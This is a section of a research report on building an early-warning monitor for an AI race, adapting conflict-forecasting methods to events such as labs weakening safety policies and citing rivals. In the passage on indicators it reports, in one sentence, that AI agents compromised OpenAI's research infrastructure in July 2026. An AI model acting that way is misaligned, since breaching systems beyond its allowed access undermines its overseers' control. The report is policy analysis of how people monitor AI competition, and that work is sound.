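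News may still be useful for forecasting, even though the ICEWS counts failed. Mueller and Rauh found that topic shares did at least as well as more than 40 variables built from news events, so the way researchers summarise the news seems to matter. Herlé suggests that adding up events by month may have hidden useful information.

*The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) reports on an EU workshop held in Brussels in March 2025, where researchers and officials concluded that existing models do not fully capture conflicts driven by international rivalry. This was their judgement, not the result of a test. They reasoned that event data show battles and attacks almost in real time but contain little information about how governments treat each other before any violence.

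One project presented at the workshop aims to measure this directly with a monthly "thermometer" for pairs of countries. It would rate their dealings on a scale from diplomatic accusations, through threats and military manoeuvres, to armed confrontation. The developers were using large language models to sort news events into these categories, with promising early results. HCSS presented tools that track diplomatic, military, economic and media ties between states, but they mainly measure current relations and do not yet forecast. Some participants doubted that large-scale conflict prediction was feasible or useful, and suggested rehearsing responses to possible scenarios instead.

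### Whether arms races lead to war

Research on arms races is the closest thing to a historical record of an AI race. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether countries that build up their armed forces against each other are more likely to go to war.

In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending to calculate how fast it was rising before the dispute, then multiplied the two countries' growth rates to get an arms-race score. The score was supposed to be high only if both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only three of the other 71. Wallace concluded that arms races were, at the very least, an important early-warning indicator.

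Diehl (1983), in an article also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, objected that Wallace had divided the world wars into separate wars between pairs of countries. If Germany fights Britain, France and Russia, this method can count three arms races and three wars, even though the fighting is all part of one war. Much of Wallace's supporting evidence came from cases like these.

The arms-race scores were also a problem. Wallace had not published them, and Diehl could not reproduce them. Because the score multiplies the two countries' growth rates in spending, it can be high when only one side is arming quickly. If one country's spending grows by 20% a year and the other's by 2%, the product is 40. If both grow by 6%, which looks much more like a race, the product is 36.

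Diehl repeated the analysis with different coding and a different score for disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. Only 3 of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with 10 of the other 74. With so few cases, chance could easily explain the difference. Diehl also found no link after separating the two centuries and accounting for one-sided build-ups.

*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) tried to settle whether arms races are linked to war by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. The link was positive and statistically significant in every combination. Removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. In one test, which applied Diehl's own measure to a larger set of disputes, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 17 of the other 204.

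The three sets of results are easier to compare if an arms race counts as a warning that a dispute will become a war.

| | Wallace | Diehl | Sample, one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes that became wars after an arms race | 82% | 25% | 26% |
| Disputes that became wars without one | 4% | 14% | 8% |
| Hit rate | 88% | 23% | 45% |
| False-alarm rate | 7% | 12% | 17% |

The first row also gives the precision of the warning, which is the share of disputes following an arms race that became wars. Wallace's result would make an arms race one of the best indicators anyone has found, but later research has supported only a weaker version. An arms race is a reason to take a dispute more seriously, because in Sample's test disputes that followed one became wars about three times as often as others. But it is a poor warning on its own, because nearly three-quarters of those disputes did not become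 wars, and more than half of the wars began without an arms race.

Sample also found that many of the apparent false alarms were early. The countries did not go to war over that dispute, but they were at war with each other within five years. Whether such a warning was right depends on the period it covers, which its makers have to set in advance.

The link also doesn't show that arms races cause wars. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that researchers still had to establish whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. For example, two countries that claim the same province may arm against each other and later fight over it, and the dispute could be the cause of both. An arms race can be a useful indicator for forecasters even if it doesn't cause war, but whether it does matters a great deal to a government that hopes to prevent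 a war by slowing the arms race.

These studies have two further limits when applied to AI. All three begin with disputes that had already become serious, so they omit arms races that never led to a dispute and can't show how often arms races end without one. The researchers also had historical spending figures, but governments at the time sometimes badly misjudged their rivals, as the United States did in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

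More importantly, these studies treat an arms race as a warning sign of war. A system monitoring the AI race would have to forecast when the race itself was about to intensify, and the studies did not test whether anyone could do that. They are more useful as evidence about what might happen after a race intensifies.

### How much is predictable at all

*Predicting armed conflict* (Cederman and Weidmann, 2017) argues that people expected more from conflict forecasting than it could deliver. More data and computing power alone will not solve the problem, it argues, because wars are rare, they arise from many people reacting to one another, and the conditions that produce them change over time.

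The objection is at least as serious for AI, where a few companies and governments make most of the decisions and could change course after reading the forecast. Mueller and Rauh assume that publishing a forecast does not change the risk, but note that if it did, publication could bring about the conflict or make the forecast wrong.

*Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific reason for doubt. The researchers grouped violent events in Africa into 5,659 chains of related fighting and described each chain with 22 sets of data on climate, geography, infrastructure, the economy and population. An algorithm sorted the chains into three clear types: major unrest, local conflicts, and sporadic or spillover violence. The researchers then checked whether knowing a conflict's type helped predict its size.

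Knowing a conflict's type hardly helped to predict its size. Uncertainty about size was about 1.3 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and knowing the type removed less than 0.1 bits. A random forest using the same background data did only slightly better.

The title claims more than the study shows. The study covers one continent and predicts the size of conflicts, so it does not test whether the same data can predict where a new one will start. But it is a useful warning that a tidy classification can be uninformative. Someone could sort AI developers into types by size, funding and location and still learn nothing about which one is about to cut its safety testing. Kushwaha and colleagues think progress may depend on finding new kinds of indicators instead of getting more out of the usual ones.

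Weak forecasts are still useful. Suppose an official has time to examine ten long-quiet countries closely. If the official picks them at random, an average of fewer than 0.4 will have an outbreak of armed conflict within a year. If the official picks ten that Mueller and Rauh's model has flagged, the average is one or two. Most of the flagged countries are false alarms, but the official finds several times as many real cases as by picking at random.

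Forecasts can also be more useful if they start from a narrower set of cases. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) points out that the chance of war between any two countries in a given year is almost zero, because most pairs, such as Indonesia and Bolivia, have nothing to fight about. Analysts usually want to know what will happen once a crisis has begun, so Rao uses a record of international crises in which leaders saw a serious threat, had little time to respond and faced a real possibility of fighting. Since 1945, 17% of these crises have become full-scale wars, and about another quarter have led to serious clashes.

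Crises that started with violence led to serious clashes or war about 61% of the time, compared with 19% for those that started with a non-violent military move, such as a mobilisation, and 23% for those that started with words or with political or economic measures. When leaders thought their country's existence was under threat, 69% of crises led to serious clashes or war, compared with 37% of less grave crises.

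These are averages from past crises, and Rao does not test them as forecasts. Waiting for a crisis raises the base rate but shortens the lead time. Still, this approach would give the makers of an AI race monitor a more manageable question. They could estimate the chance of escalation after a specific event, such as a new export ban or a rival's unexpected advance, rather than in an ordinary month. They would need a record of such events that includes those not followed by escalation.

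## Defining the event an AI race warning would predict

Conflict forecasters can score their models against records kept by others, who have already defined what counts as a conflict. Several of the systems described so far use the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which records a conflict once it causes at least 25 deaths in a year. Nobody keeps such a record for the AI race, so the makers of a warning system would have to define the event themselves. Their definition would affect how often the event is recorded and how accurate the forecasts look.

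### How 25 deaths became a standard

The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) sets four conditions for an armed conflict. Two organised parties use armed force against each other. At least one is the government of a state. They disagree over who governs or who controls a territory. The fighting between them kills at least 25 people in a calendar year.

The older Correlates of War project used a threshold of 1,000 battle deaths (Gleditsch, Wallensteen and colleagues, 2002, *Armed Conflict 1946–2001*). In *Interview with Peter Wallensteen* (Pfanner, 2009), UCDP's founder explains that the programme deliberately set its threshold low, at 25, to catch conflicts while they were still small. Researchers could then study prevention and see which small conflicts grew, and surprisingly few did. The programme counts deaths rather than injuries because people disagree about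 what counts as a wound.

UCDP's definition leaves out some deaths. It requires at least 25 deaths in a calendar year, so if fighting kills 30 people between November and February, but fewer than 25 in either year, UCDP doesn't record a conflict. It also doesn't record one if two rebel groups fight the government separately and each fight kills 20 people. UCDP excludes deaths from hunger and disease caused by war, which some other datasets include, according to Our World in Data.

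A warning system for the AI race could borrow some of UCDP's rules. UCDP's coders record what the parties say they are fighting over and leave the deeper causes to other researchers. They also record two start dates, one for the first death and one for the day the toll reached 25 in a year. In Eritrea the first deaths came in 1961, but the toll did not reach 25 in a year until 1964. A warning issued in 1962 would therefore have counted as early only if the conflict was dated from the 25th death.

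UCDP also keeps a list of unclear cases, which its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as conflicts that probably qualify but for which UCDP lacks information on one condition, such as the number of deaths. Managers and directors make the final decision about what enters the data.

### What a different definition does to accuracy

*What Is Civil War?* (Sambanis, 2004) compares a dozen ways of coding civil wars and shows how much such choices matter. For 1960 to 1993, the correlation between any two lists of war starts ranged from 0.42 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. The lowest correlation was between the 1994 Correlates of War list and an early version of the UCDP/PRIO data, and the highest was between two editions of the same list.

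A correlation of 0.42 is low enough that a good forecast of one list can score badly against the other. Suppose each list had a war starting in 2% of country-years. The lists would share only about 43% of their war starts, so a model that predicted one list perfectly would have a hit rate of about 43% on the other. Some of this disagreement is only about the year in which a war began, but a forecast for the wrong year would still count as a miss.

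Sambanis found that only some conclusions about the causes of civil war held up under every definition of it. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl later repeated several studies that used UCDP data and reached a similar conclusion. Both papers tested explanations, but forecasts depend just as much on the definition. A stricter definition makes the event rarer, which lowers precision, the share of warnings that are correct. If a model has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, 53% of its warnings are correct when the event happens in 10% of cases, but only 17% when it happens in 2%.

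### What could play the same part for AI

An AI race warning system would ideally predict an event that outsiders can verify, that happens often enough to test forecasts, that matters, and that the people involved can't easily hide or stage. No candidate meets all four requirements. The ratings below are judgements.

| Event | Can outsiders see it? | How often? | Harm | How easy to manipulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
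| Company weakens a written safety commitment and cites rivals | Yes, in published text | Every year or two | Indirect | Easy: leave out the rivals |
| Company cuts testing time before a release | Rarely, mostly through leaks | Perhaps often | Direct | Easy: redefine when testing began |
| Company releases a model before promised safeguards are ready | Only if the promise was specific | Rare | Direct | Fairly easy: promise less |
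| State adds chip or mineral controls and a rival retaliates | Yes, in published rules | Fairly often | Mostly economic at first | Hard to hide, but the stated reason may be false |
| State starts a crash programme | Partly, since it may be secret | Very rare | Potentially severe | Easy: announce one without funding it, or fund one quietly |
| Sabotage or seizure of AI assets | Seizure yes, sabotage often not | Rare, as far as anyone knows | Severe | Easy to deny |
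| Talks between states collapse | Partly | Rare | Indirect | Easy: keep meeting without progress |
| A pause or agreement holds (de-escalation) | Only if it had clear terms | Rare | Reduces risk | Easy: pause something already delayed |

Cuts to testing time come closest to the danger, but they are hard to verify. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A coder would need to know how long each review took, and only the company has a complete record.

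Missed promises are easier to see when companies report them. In its public log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that a round of tests finished three days late. A warning system that depended on such admissions would mostly penalise companies that were honest about small lapses.

Among the state events, export controls are the easiest to observe, because exporters have to know the rules. Retaliation is harder to establish. In 2023, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips, but it cited national security, not American controls. A coder would have to decide in advance whether to count a restriction as retaliation if it follows a rival's within, say, 60 days, whatever reason the government gives.

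A crash programme would matter more, but its start is hard to pinpoint. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this as a sign that many Americans already believe a race is under way. A recommendation isn't binding, so the definition should require a budget and an agency in charge, though it would still miss a secret programme.

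Harm is the hardest of the four to judge, since there is little record of what follows these events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely competition among developers or states was to cause a catastrophe in the next five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The average estimate was 16.6% if nobody took new precautions, and between 5% and 10% with practical precautions. These are opinions about competition as a whole, so they justify monitoring it but cannot show that any one event in the table leads to catastrophe.

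A system that records only escalation cannot show that a danger has passed. UCDP ends a conflict episode after a full calendar year in which the fighting stays below its threshold, and a similar rule would suit AI. The system would record de-escalation when a pause had lasted to its promised date, or when all parties had kept an agreement for a year. An announcement of a pause would not count by itself, and neither would the pledges of 2026, which a later section covers.

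*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes one such agreement, under which developers would all pause if a model crossed a safety threshold. It also quotes OpenAI's promise that if a safety-minded project comes close to artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Coders could record either event only if the terms specified who decides that a threshold has been crossed or that a project is close.

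### One event in full

The first event in the table is the best one to work through, because its evidence is public, dated and permanent.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Wording | A company removes, narrows or makes conditional a published commitment to test, protect or withhold its models, and gives what other developers do or may do as a reason |
| Actors | Anthropic and OpenAI here; a working system would add every frontier developer with a published safety policy |
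| Date | The day the new policy takes effect |
| Forecast window | Six months, with a separate probability for each company |
| Sources that settle it | The policy, its list of changes and the company's own announcement; news reports can only prompt a check |
| Grades | *Minor* if the company gives itself permission to lower safeguards later; *major* if it drops or narrows a commitment now |

OpenAI provided the first test case in April 2025, when it revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that ties its safeguards to how dangerous its models might be. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require." OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm the rival's release. It would also have to judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge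 the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The clause makes a commitment depend on rivals, so it meets the definition. OpenAI described it in its announcement of the revision, and Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism. But it is a minor event because it lowered no safeguard when it took effect. One could even argue that it restrained OpenAI, which could always have rewritten its policy without meeting any conditions. If OpenAI ever used the clause, that would be a separate, major event, and easy to spot because the company would have to announce it.

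The second test case is clearer. Anthropic's policy had committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to pause as part of the old version. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the change was "driven by a collective action problem," because if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

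This is a major event, but three details make it a hard case for the definition. The policy says the feared situation "has not yet arisen," so a definition limited to what rivals have already done would miss this event. Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons in its announcement, including unclear test results and a political climate hostile to regulation. Coders could argue at length about whether rivals were the *main* reason, so the definition requires only that they were *a* reason. The rewrite also strengthened parts of the policy by adding regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. Coders should record those gains separately, because judging whether the policy is better or worse overall would bring back the arguments the definition is meant to avoid.

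The same document describes possible de-escalation events. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model powerful enough to double the pace of AI progress, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It makes a similar promise for when all its leading competitors can already make such a case. The version that took effect in July 2026 still has a section of commitments related to competitors. An actual delay under one of these promises would count as de-escalation, but the promise alone would not.

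The table applies the definition to the April 2025 OpenAI revision and to every Anthropic revision from the first policy in September 2023 to May 2026.

| Revision | Did it weaken a commitment? | Rivals given as a reason? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Yes: longest gap between tests went from three to six months | No | Near miss |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | No: added new danger thresholds | No | No event |
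| OpenAI, April 2025 | Conditionally | Yes | Minor event |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Yes: security standard no longer covered some insider threats | No | Near miss |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Yes: dropped a commitment to act regardless of rivals | Yes | Major event |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | No: clarified that it may still pause | No | No event |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | No: strengthened outside review | No | No event |
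| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Unclear: revised a weapons threshold | No | No event |

That makes two events in eight revisions. The two companies had safety policies for a combined ten or so half-year periods, so the base rate is roughly 20% per company per half-year. Counting only major events would leave one event and a base rate of 10%. Counting any weakening, whatever the reason, would give at least four events and a base rate of at least 40%. Small changes in the definition's wording can therefore quadruple the base rate, which also changes the precision of any forecast.

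The count is also not fully independent, because both cases were already known when the wording was drafted, so it was almost certain to cover them. A fair test would fix the rules now, apply them only to later revisions, and have two people code each revision separately to see how often they disagree.

The definition's worst weakness is that companies can manipulate it. A company that didn't want to appear in the count could weaken its policy without citing rivals as a reason. Another might blame rivals for a change it wanted to make anyway, because that sounds better than saying it wanted to save money. UCDP has a similar problem in Mexico, where cartels have killed thousands of people but rarely claim responsibility. Its coders often can't tell which group did the killing, so its figures for these conflicts are far too low.

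The near misses offer some protection. If companies kept weakening their policies but stopped mentioning rivals, near misses would rise as events fell, and the system's makers would know the definition no longer worked. They could then count every weakening, which is harder to hide because old versions of a policy usually remain available for comparison.

### One race or several

All of this assumes a single "AI race". Kahl and Mitre argue in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that the United States is in at least five races with China. The two countries compete to invent the most capable AI, to use it in their armed forces and intelligence services, to spread it through their economies, and to supply the chips, data centres and standards that other countries depend on. The fifth is a race to the bottom, in which both are tempted to neglect safety.

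These races have different leaders. Kahl and Mitre think American companies narrowly lead in invention but China leads in using AI in physical industries such as manufacturing. The races also differ in how dangerous they are. A country that brings AI into its factories faster than its rival may simply become richer. Only the race to the bottom is dangerous by definition, and the worked example is an attempt to measure that race.

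A single index would hide these differences. Suppose it averaged scores for the five races, and in one month the score for the race to the bottom rose by 20 points while the score for the contest for foreign markets fell by 20. The index would not change, although the situation had become more dangerous. Its makers could give safety more weight, but they have no record of past AI disasters to base the weights on.

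UCDP's experience also supports keeping separate counts. Wallensteen's team separates wars involving a state, fighting between other groups, and attacks on civilians. In Rwanda in the early 1990s, the armed conflict was small and the genocide killed perhaps 800,000 people, but Wallensteen recalls that the United Nations focused on the armed conflict.

The United States and China may not both be racing. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), even though American politicians talk as if it were. An index that combined both countries' behaviour could rise because of American actions alone, much as Wallace's arms-race score could be high when only one side was arming quickly.

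Still, the races might move together, since a new export ban could also push companies to release models sooner. If several years of separate counts showed that they do, combining the counts would lose little information and give officials one number to follow. Until then, each forecast should name one kind of event and one actor, such as the chance that a particular company will weaken its safety policy within six months and cite rivals as the reason.

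## Choosing indicators of AI competition and collecting the data

Once the makers of a warning system have defined the event, they need indicators, which are measurable signs that change before the event happens. Conflict forecasters use indicators that change slowly, such as infant mortality, to identify places at risk, and ones that change quickly, such as news coverage, to help predict when conflict will start.

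An AI monitor would need both slow-changing and fast-changing indicators. A country's power supply and its access to advanced chips affect whether it can race at all, but they change little from month to month. A new export ban or a sudden cut in safety testing could be a sign that the race is about to intensify.

Tests on past data often use late or corrected figures that nobody had at the time, so they miss errors like the one that raised VIEWS's risk estimate for Ghana.

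Someone monitoring AI could easily make the same mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave figures for the resulting drop in training. A model that used those figures to "forecast" events in August would look accurate in a test, but no outsider could have made that forecast in August. A monitor should therefore store every figure with the date it became public, and keep the old version when the publisher revises it.

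### How to tell a good indicator from a bad one

A good indicator appears much more often when a race is escalating than when the industry is merely growing. Its *likelihood ratio* is the hit rate (how often it appears during escalation) divided by the false-alarm rate (how often it appears during ordinary growth). An indicator with a ratio of 1 is useless. When Sample tested arms races as warnings that a dispute would become a war, they had a hit rate of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 17%, which gives a ratio of about 2.6.

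Capital spending is the most obvious candidate for an indicator of AI competition. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. An 80% rise in one year is consistent with a race, but the companies would also build more data centres if they had more customers. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of the competition between the United States and China, notes that serving a model to millions of users can take more computing power than building it.

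When a company loosens a safety rule and names its rivals as a reason, that is a much rarer sign, and growth alone doesn't explain it. The table uses invented numbers to compare the two signs over 100 half-years, 20 of them with escalation.

| Sign | Appears in the 20 escalating periods | Appears in the 80 periods of mere growth | Likelihood ratio | Chance of escalation when the sign appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
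| Spending rises sharply | 18 | 64 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Safety rule loosened, rivals named | 4 | 2 | 8 | 67% |

Escalation happens in 20% of the periods. A sharp rise in spending raises the estimated chance of escalation to only 22%, while a loosened rule raises it to more than 60%. But companies loosened a rule in only 4 of the 20 escalating periods, so the chance is still 17% when no company has loosened one.

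The previous section used this kind of rule change as the event to forecast, so it cannot also be an indicator for that forecast. It could still help forecast other events, such as a rival loosening its own rules or cutting its testing within six months.

Nobody can calculate real ratios yet, because there are too few recorded cases. Until then, the makers of a monitor can ask what else would produce the same sign, and how often. They can also try to rule out innocent explanations. For example, if a company raised its spending plan a week after a rival did, without reporting any new customers, that would be better evidence of racing than a high spending total.

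### The main families of indicators

The table rates ten indicators. The ratings are judgements, and the last column applies the test above.

| Indicator | Source | Delay | Who can see it | How easy to fake | Separates racing from growth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and data centres | Company accounts, building permits, power contracts | Months | Anyone in the US; partly in China | Hard for buildings, easier for what runs inside | Poorly |
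| Capability gap between companies | Public tests, outside evaluators | Days after a release | Anyone, for released models | Fairly easy: tune a model to the test | Poorly |
| Capability gap between the US and China | Same | Days to a year | Same | Same | Poorly |
| Time between releases | Company announcements | None | Anyone | Easy: give a small update a new name | Somewhat |
| Length of safety testing | Company records, dates when evaluators got access | Weeks, or never published | Companies; evaluators in part | Easy: redefine when testing began | Well |
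| Share of AI research done by AI | Company reports | A month or more | Companies | Easy: choose a convenient definition | Poorly |
| Secrecy | Time from a model's first internal use to its release | Months, or never published | Mostly companies | Easy: give a later start date | Somewhat |
| Export controls | Published rules | None | Anyone | Hard to hide, but the stated reason may be false | Well |
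| Official language | Speeches, strategies, hearings | None | Anyone | Very easy | Somewhat |
| Contacts between governments | Official announcements | Days; years for secret talks | Partly | Easy: meet without progress | Somewhat |

Most of the indicators that are easiest to collect don't distinguish racing from growth well. Export controls are the main exception, since they are public and aimed at a rival. The length of safety testing distinguishes the two much better than most easily collected indicators, but outsiders rarely see it.

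**Computing power.** JPMorganChase puts installed data-centre capacity at 53.7 gigawatts in the United States and 31.9 in China, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. It estimates 2025 AI spending at $490 billion for American firms and $98 billion for Chinese firms, a ratio of 5 to 1. The two ratios don't conflict, because capacity includes older buildings and non-AI computing. But a monitor that switched from one measure to the other would wrongly report a change in the American lead.

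The Chinese capacity figure could also be misleadingly high or low. JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80% of China's data centres may be idle, largely because the country lacks advanced servers to put in them. But smuggled chips would not appear in official trade figures. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) quotes the chairman of a US House committee calling chip smuggling "a pervasive threat."

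**Capability gaps.** Stanford University's yearly AI Index compares the best American and Chinese models by their scores on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Fortune (2026) reported that the American lead fell from more than 300 points in May 2023 to 39 points in March 2026. Arena uses the Elo scale, as chess rankings do, so a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model in about 56% of direct comparisons, down from about 85% in 2023.

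The gap hardly moved in the last year of that period when measured in time. The security company Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) estimated in May 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave the same range for its new V4 model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The two estimates come from different sources, and one is a developer's view of its own product. Still, a monitor's makers would have to decide in advance whether to measure the gap in points or months, or they could pick whichever supported their story.

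A smaller gap could also make the leader hurry, or it could convince the follower that it no longer needs to. The gap is of little use as an indicator if nobody knows whether narrowing or widening is dangerous.

**The pace of releases and testing.** Release dates are public, but each company decides what counts as a new model. Shorter gaps between releases could also reflect better tools rather than more competition. Government evaluators could partly measure testing time by recording how many days they had with each model before its release. This record would leave out the company's own tests, but the company could not change it without the evaluators knowing.

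**AI research done by AI.** A race could speed up quickly if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. The leading companies now publish figures on this, but they measure different things. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate for its own model. OpenAI calculated that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent time for each workday of human labour. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives OpenAI's later estimate that in October agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March.

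These differences matter if someone uses the number to trigger a decision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review by the American research organisation RAND, suggests that planners should revise slower forecasts of AI progress if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Measured by working time, OpenAI was already well past that threshold in August, since agents supplied 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays. By Anthropic's measure, Anthropic was only about halfway to that threshold.

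Researchers may not be able to say reliably how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues cite a controlled trial with early-2025 tools in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. Newer tools are far better, but the trial is still a reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. Sarma and colleagues also note that companies may need more automation just to keep up their current pace, so a rising share of automated work doesn't prove that progress is accelerating.

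**Secrecy.** *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents an economic model in which AI companies can agree to slow down but see a rival's new capabilities only after release. A longer delay between building an AI system and releasing it lets a company that breaks the agreement gain a bigger lead before rivals respond, which makes breaking it more tempting. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that a monitor should track the delay.

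Other kinds of secrecy are harder to interpret. Some Chinese companies, for example, have begun to restrict access to their best models. JPMorganChase lists several possible reasons, including the need to make money, safety concerns and the models' strategic value, but only the last has much to do with racing.

New **export controls** are clear, dated events, but a period without them can wrongly suggest that competition has eased. By May 2026 the US and Chinese governments had settled into informal restraint after a destabilising round of controls in 2025. JPMorganChase explains that Washington was reluctant to retaliate while it depended on Chinese minerals. A monitor that counted only new controls would have recorded a calmer race, though the two sides may have held back only because further conflict would hurt them. Tracking bills in the US Congress would give an earlier signal than tracking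 final rules, but with more false alarms, because most bills never become law.

**Official language.** In March 2026 the annual threat assessment from the US intelligence agencies described China as the most capable competitor in AI and warned that it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. China set its 2030 goal in a public plan in 2017, so a monitor should look for changes in wording rather than for wording that sounds alarming, as Mueller and Rauh tracked changes in the share of news on each topic. It could measure, for example, what share of a government's statements on AI mention the rival country each month.

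Specialists disagree about the Chinese government's aims. Recorded Future judged that both China and the United States almost certainly see leadership in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as critical to national security. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a tool and that AGI is not their goal. If Chan is right, much of China's building programme is evidence of industrial policy rather than of a race to AGI.

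**Contacts between governments.** A useful record of these contacts would note whether each meeting produced a commitment and whether a planned meeting failed to take place. JPMorganChase's history of contacts between the US and China includes meetings with different results. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start talks on AI risks, and officials held the first formal meeting in May 2024. Later that year the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the talks did not get much further. In February 2026 both countries attended a summit on military AI, but neither signed its list of 20 principles. In May, after a summit in Beijing, China announced a new dialogue between the governments. A simple count of meetings would treat the February summit and the nuclear agreement as equal.

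### Who already tracks what

A monitoring system could build on existing data. Epoch AI, a research group, regularly updates a database of trends in computing power, hardware efficiency, electricity use and training costs. Another group, METR, estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Sarma and colleagues cite its finding that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Stanford's AI Index covers model performance, patents, publications and robots, but it appears only once a year.

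The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades the leading companies' safety practices with a panel of outside experts. Its ratings come closer to measuring a race to the bottom than any count of chips. But a grade combines many judgements, and if the criteria change between editions, a lower grade does not necessarily mean a company has become less careful. A monitor would do better to use the individual answers behind the grades, such as whether a company published its test results before a release.

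Governments also test AI models themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has combined results from five fields, including cyber skills and mathematics, into one chart of American and Chinese models over time. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most capable model on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer. The institute has also tested some models before their release, which gives it a little information that the public doesn't have.

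JPMorganChase's geopolitics centre has proposed the broadest list. It divides the contest between the United States and China into policy, hardware, models, energy, finance, society and the military, and names a few developments to watch in each. These include whether Chinese firms can make advanced chips in volume without the best equipment, whether they restrict more of their models, and whether big companies cut their investment plans. The centre wrote the list for businesses that want to know which country is gaining, so most items track who is ahead rather than whether the competition is becoming more dangerous. The centre also judges each country's advantage qualitatively and sets no numerical thresholds, so nobody could score the list as a forecast.

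In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues conclude that there are no real-time indicators to give early warning of rapid gains in capability, and that annual assessments will be too slow if such gains come in the late 2020s. They want a dashboard that also tracks the share of research tasks done by AI, companies' results on tests for dangerous abilities, and the use of AI agents in critical work. They would rather combine several imperfect signals than rely on a single number.

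Even that dashboard would leave a large gap, because it would not measure how rivals treat each other. The review proposes indicators in five areas: reasoning, automated research, economic value, spending on computing, and abilities that matter for national security. These all measure what AI can do or what it costs, so the makers of a race monitor would have to collect their own data on safety rules, testing times and government contacts.

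The review rates trends in computing power and capital investment as highly robust signals, based on how consistent and independent they are as evidence of when AGI might arrive. This is compatible with the low ratings in the table above, because high spending can be good evidence that companies expect rapid progress but poor evidence that they are racing each other.

### Data that only the companies hold

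The most useful data are mostly private, such as how long a company tested a model, when it first used the model internally, how it divides its computing power and how much of its code AI writes. JPMorganChase notes that neither governments nor companies have an incentive to reveal their progress or their difficulties, so the state of the competition usually stays hidden until some event exposes it. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 was such an event. The American chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value the following week because investors had thought the American lead was larger.

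Recorded Future compares the situation to the "missile gap", when American leaders overestimated the Soviet arsenal until satellite images gave them reliable data in 1961. The comparison is only partly valid, because satellite images can show a data centre but not which model is running inside or whether anyone has tested it.

Outsiders who track only a company's total use of computing power can miss large shifts between models, as OpenAI's figures for August 2026 show. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, whose share rose by 17%, making up for about 85% of the drop. Anyone measuring total use would have seen almost no change. The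 shift also shows that a pause on one model may not amount to de-escalation.
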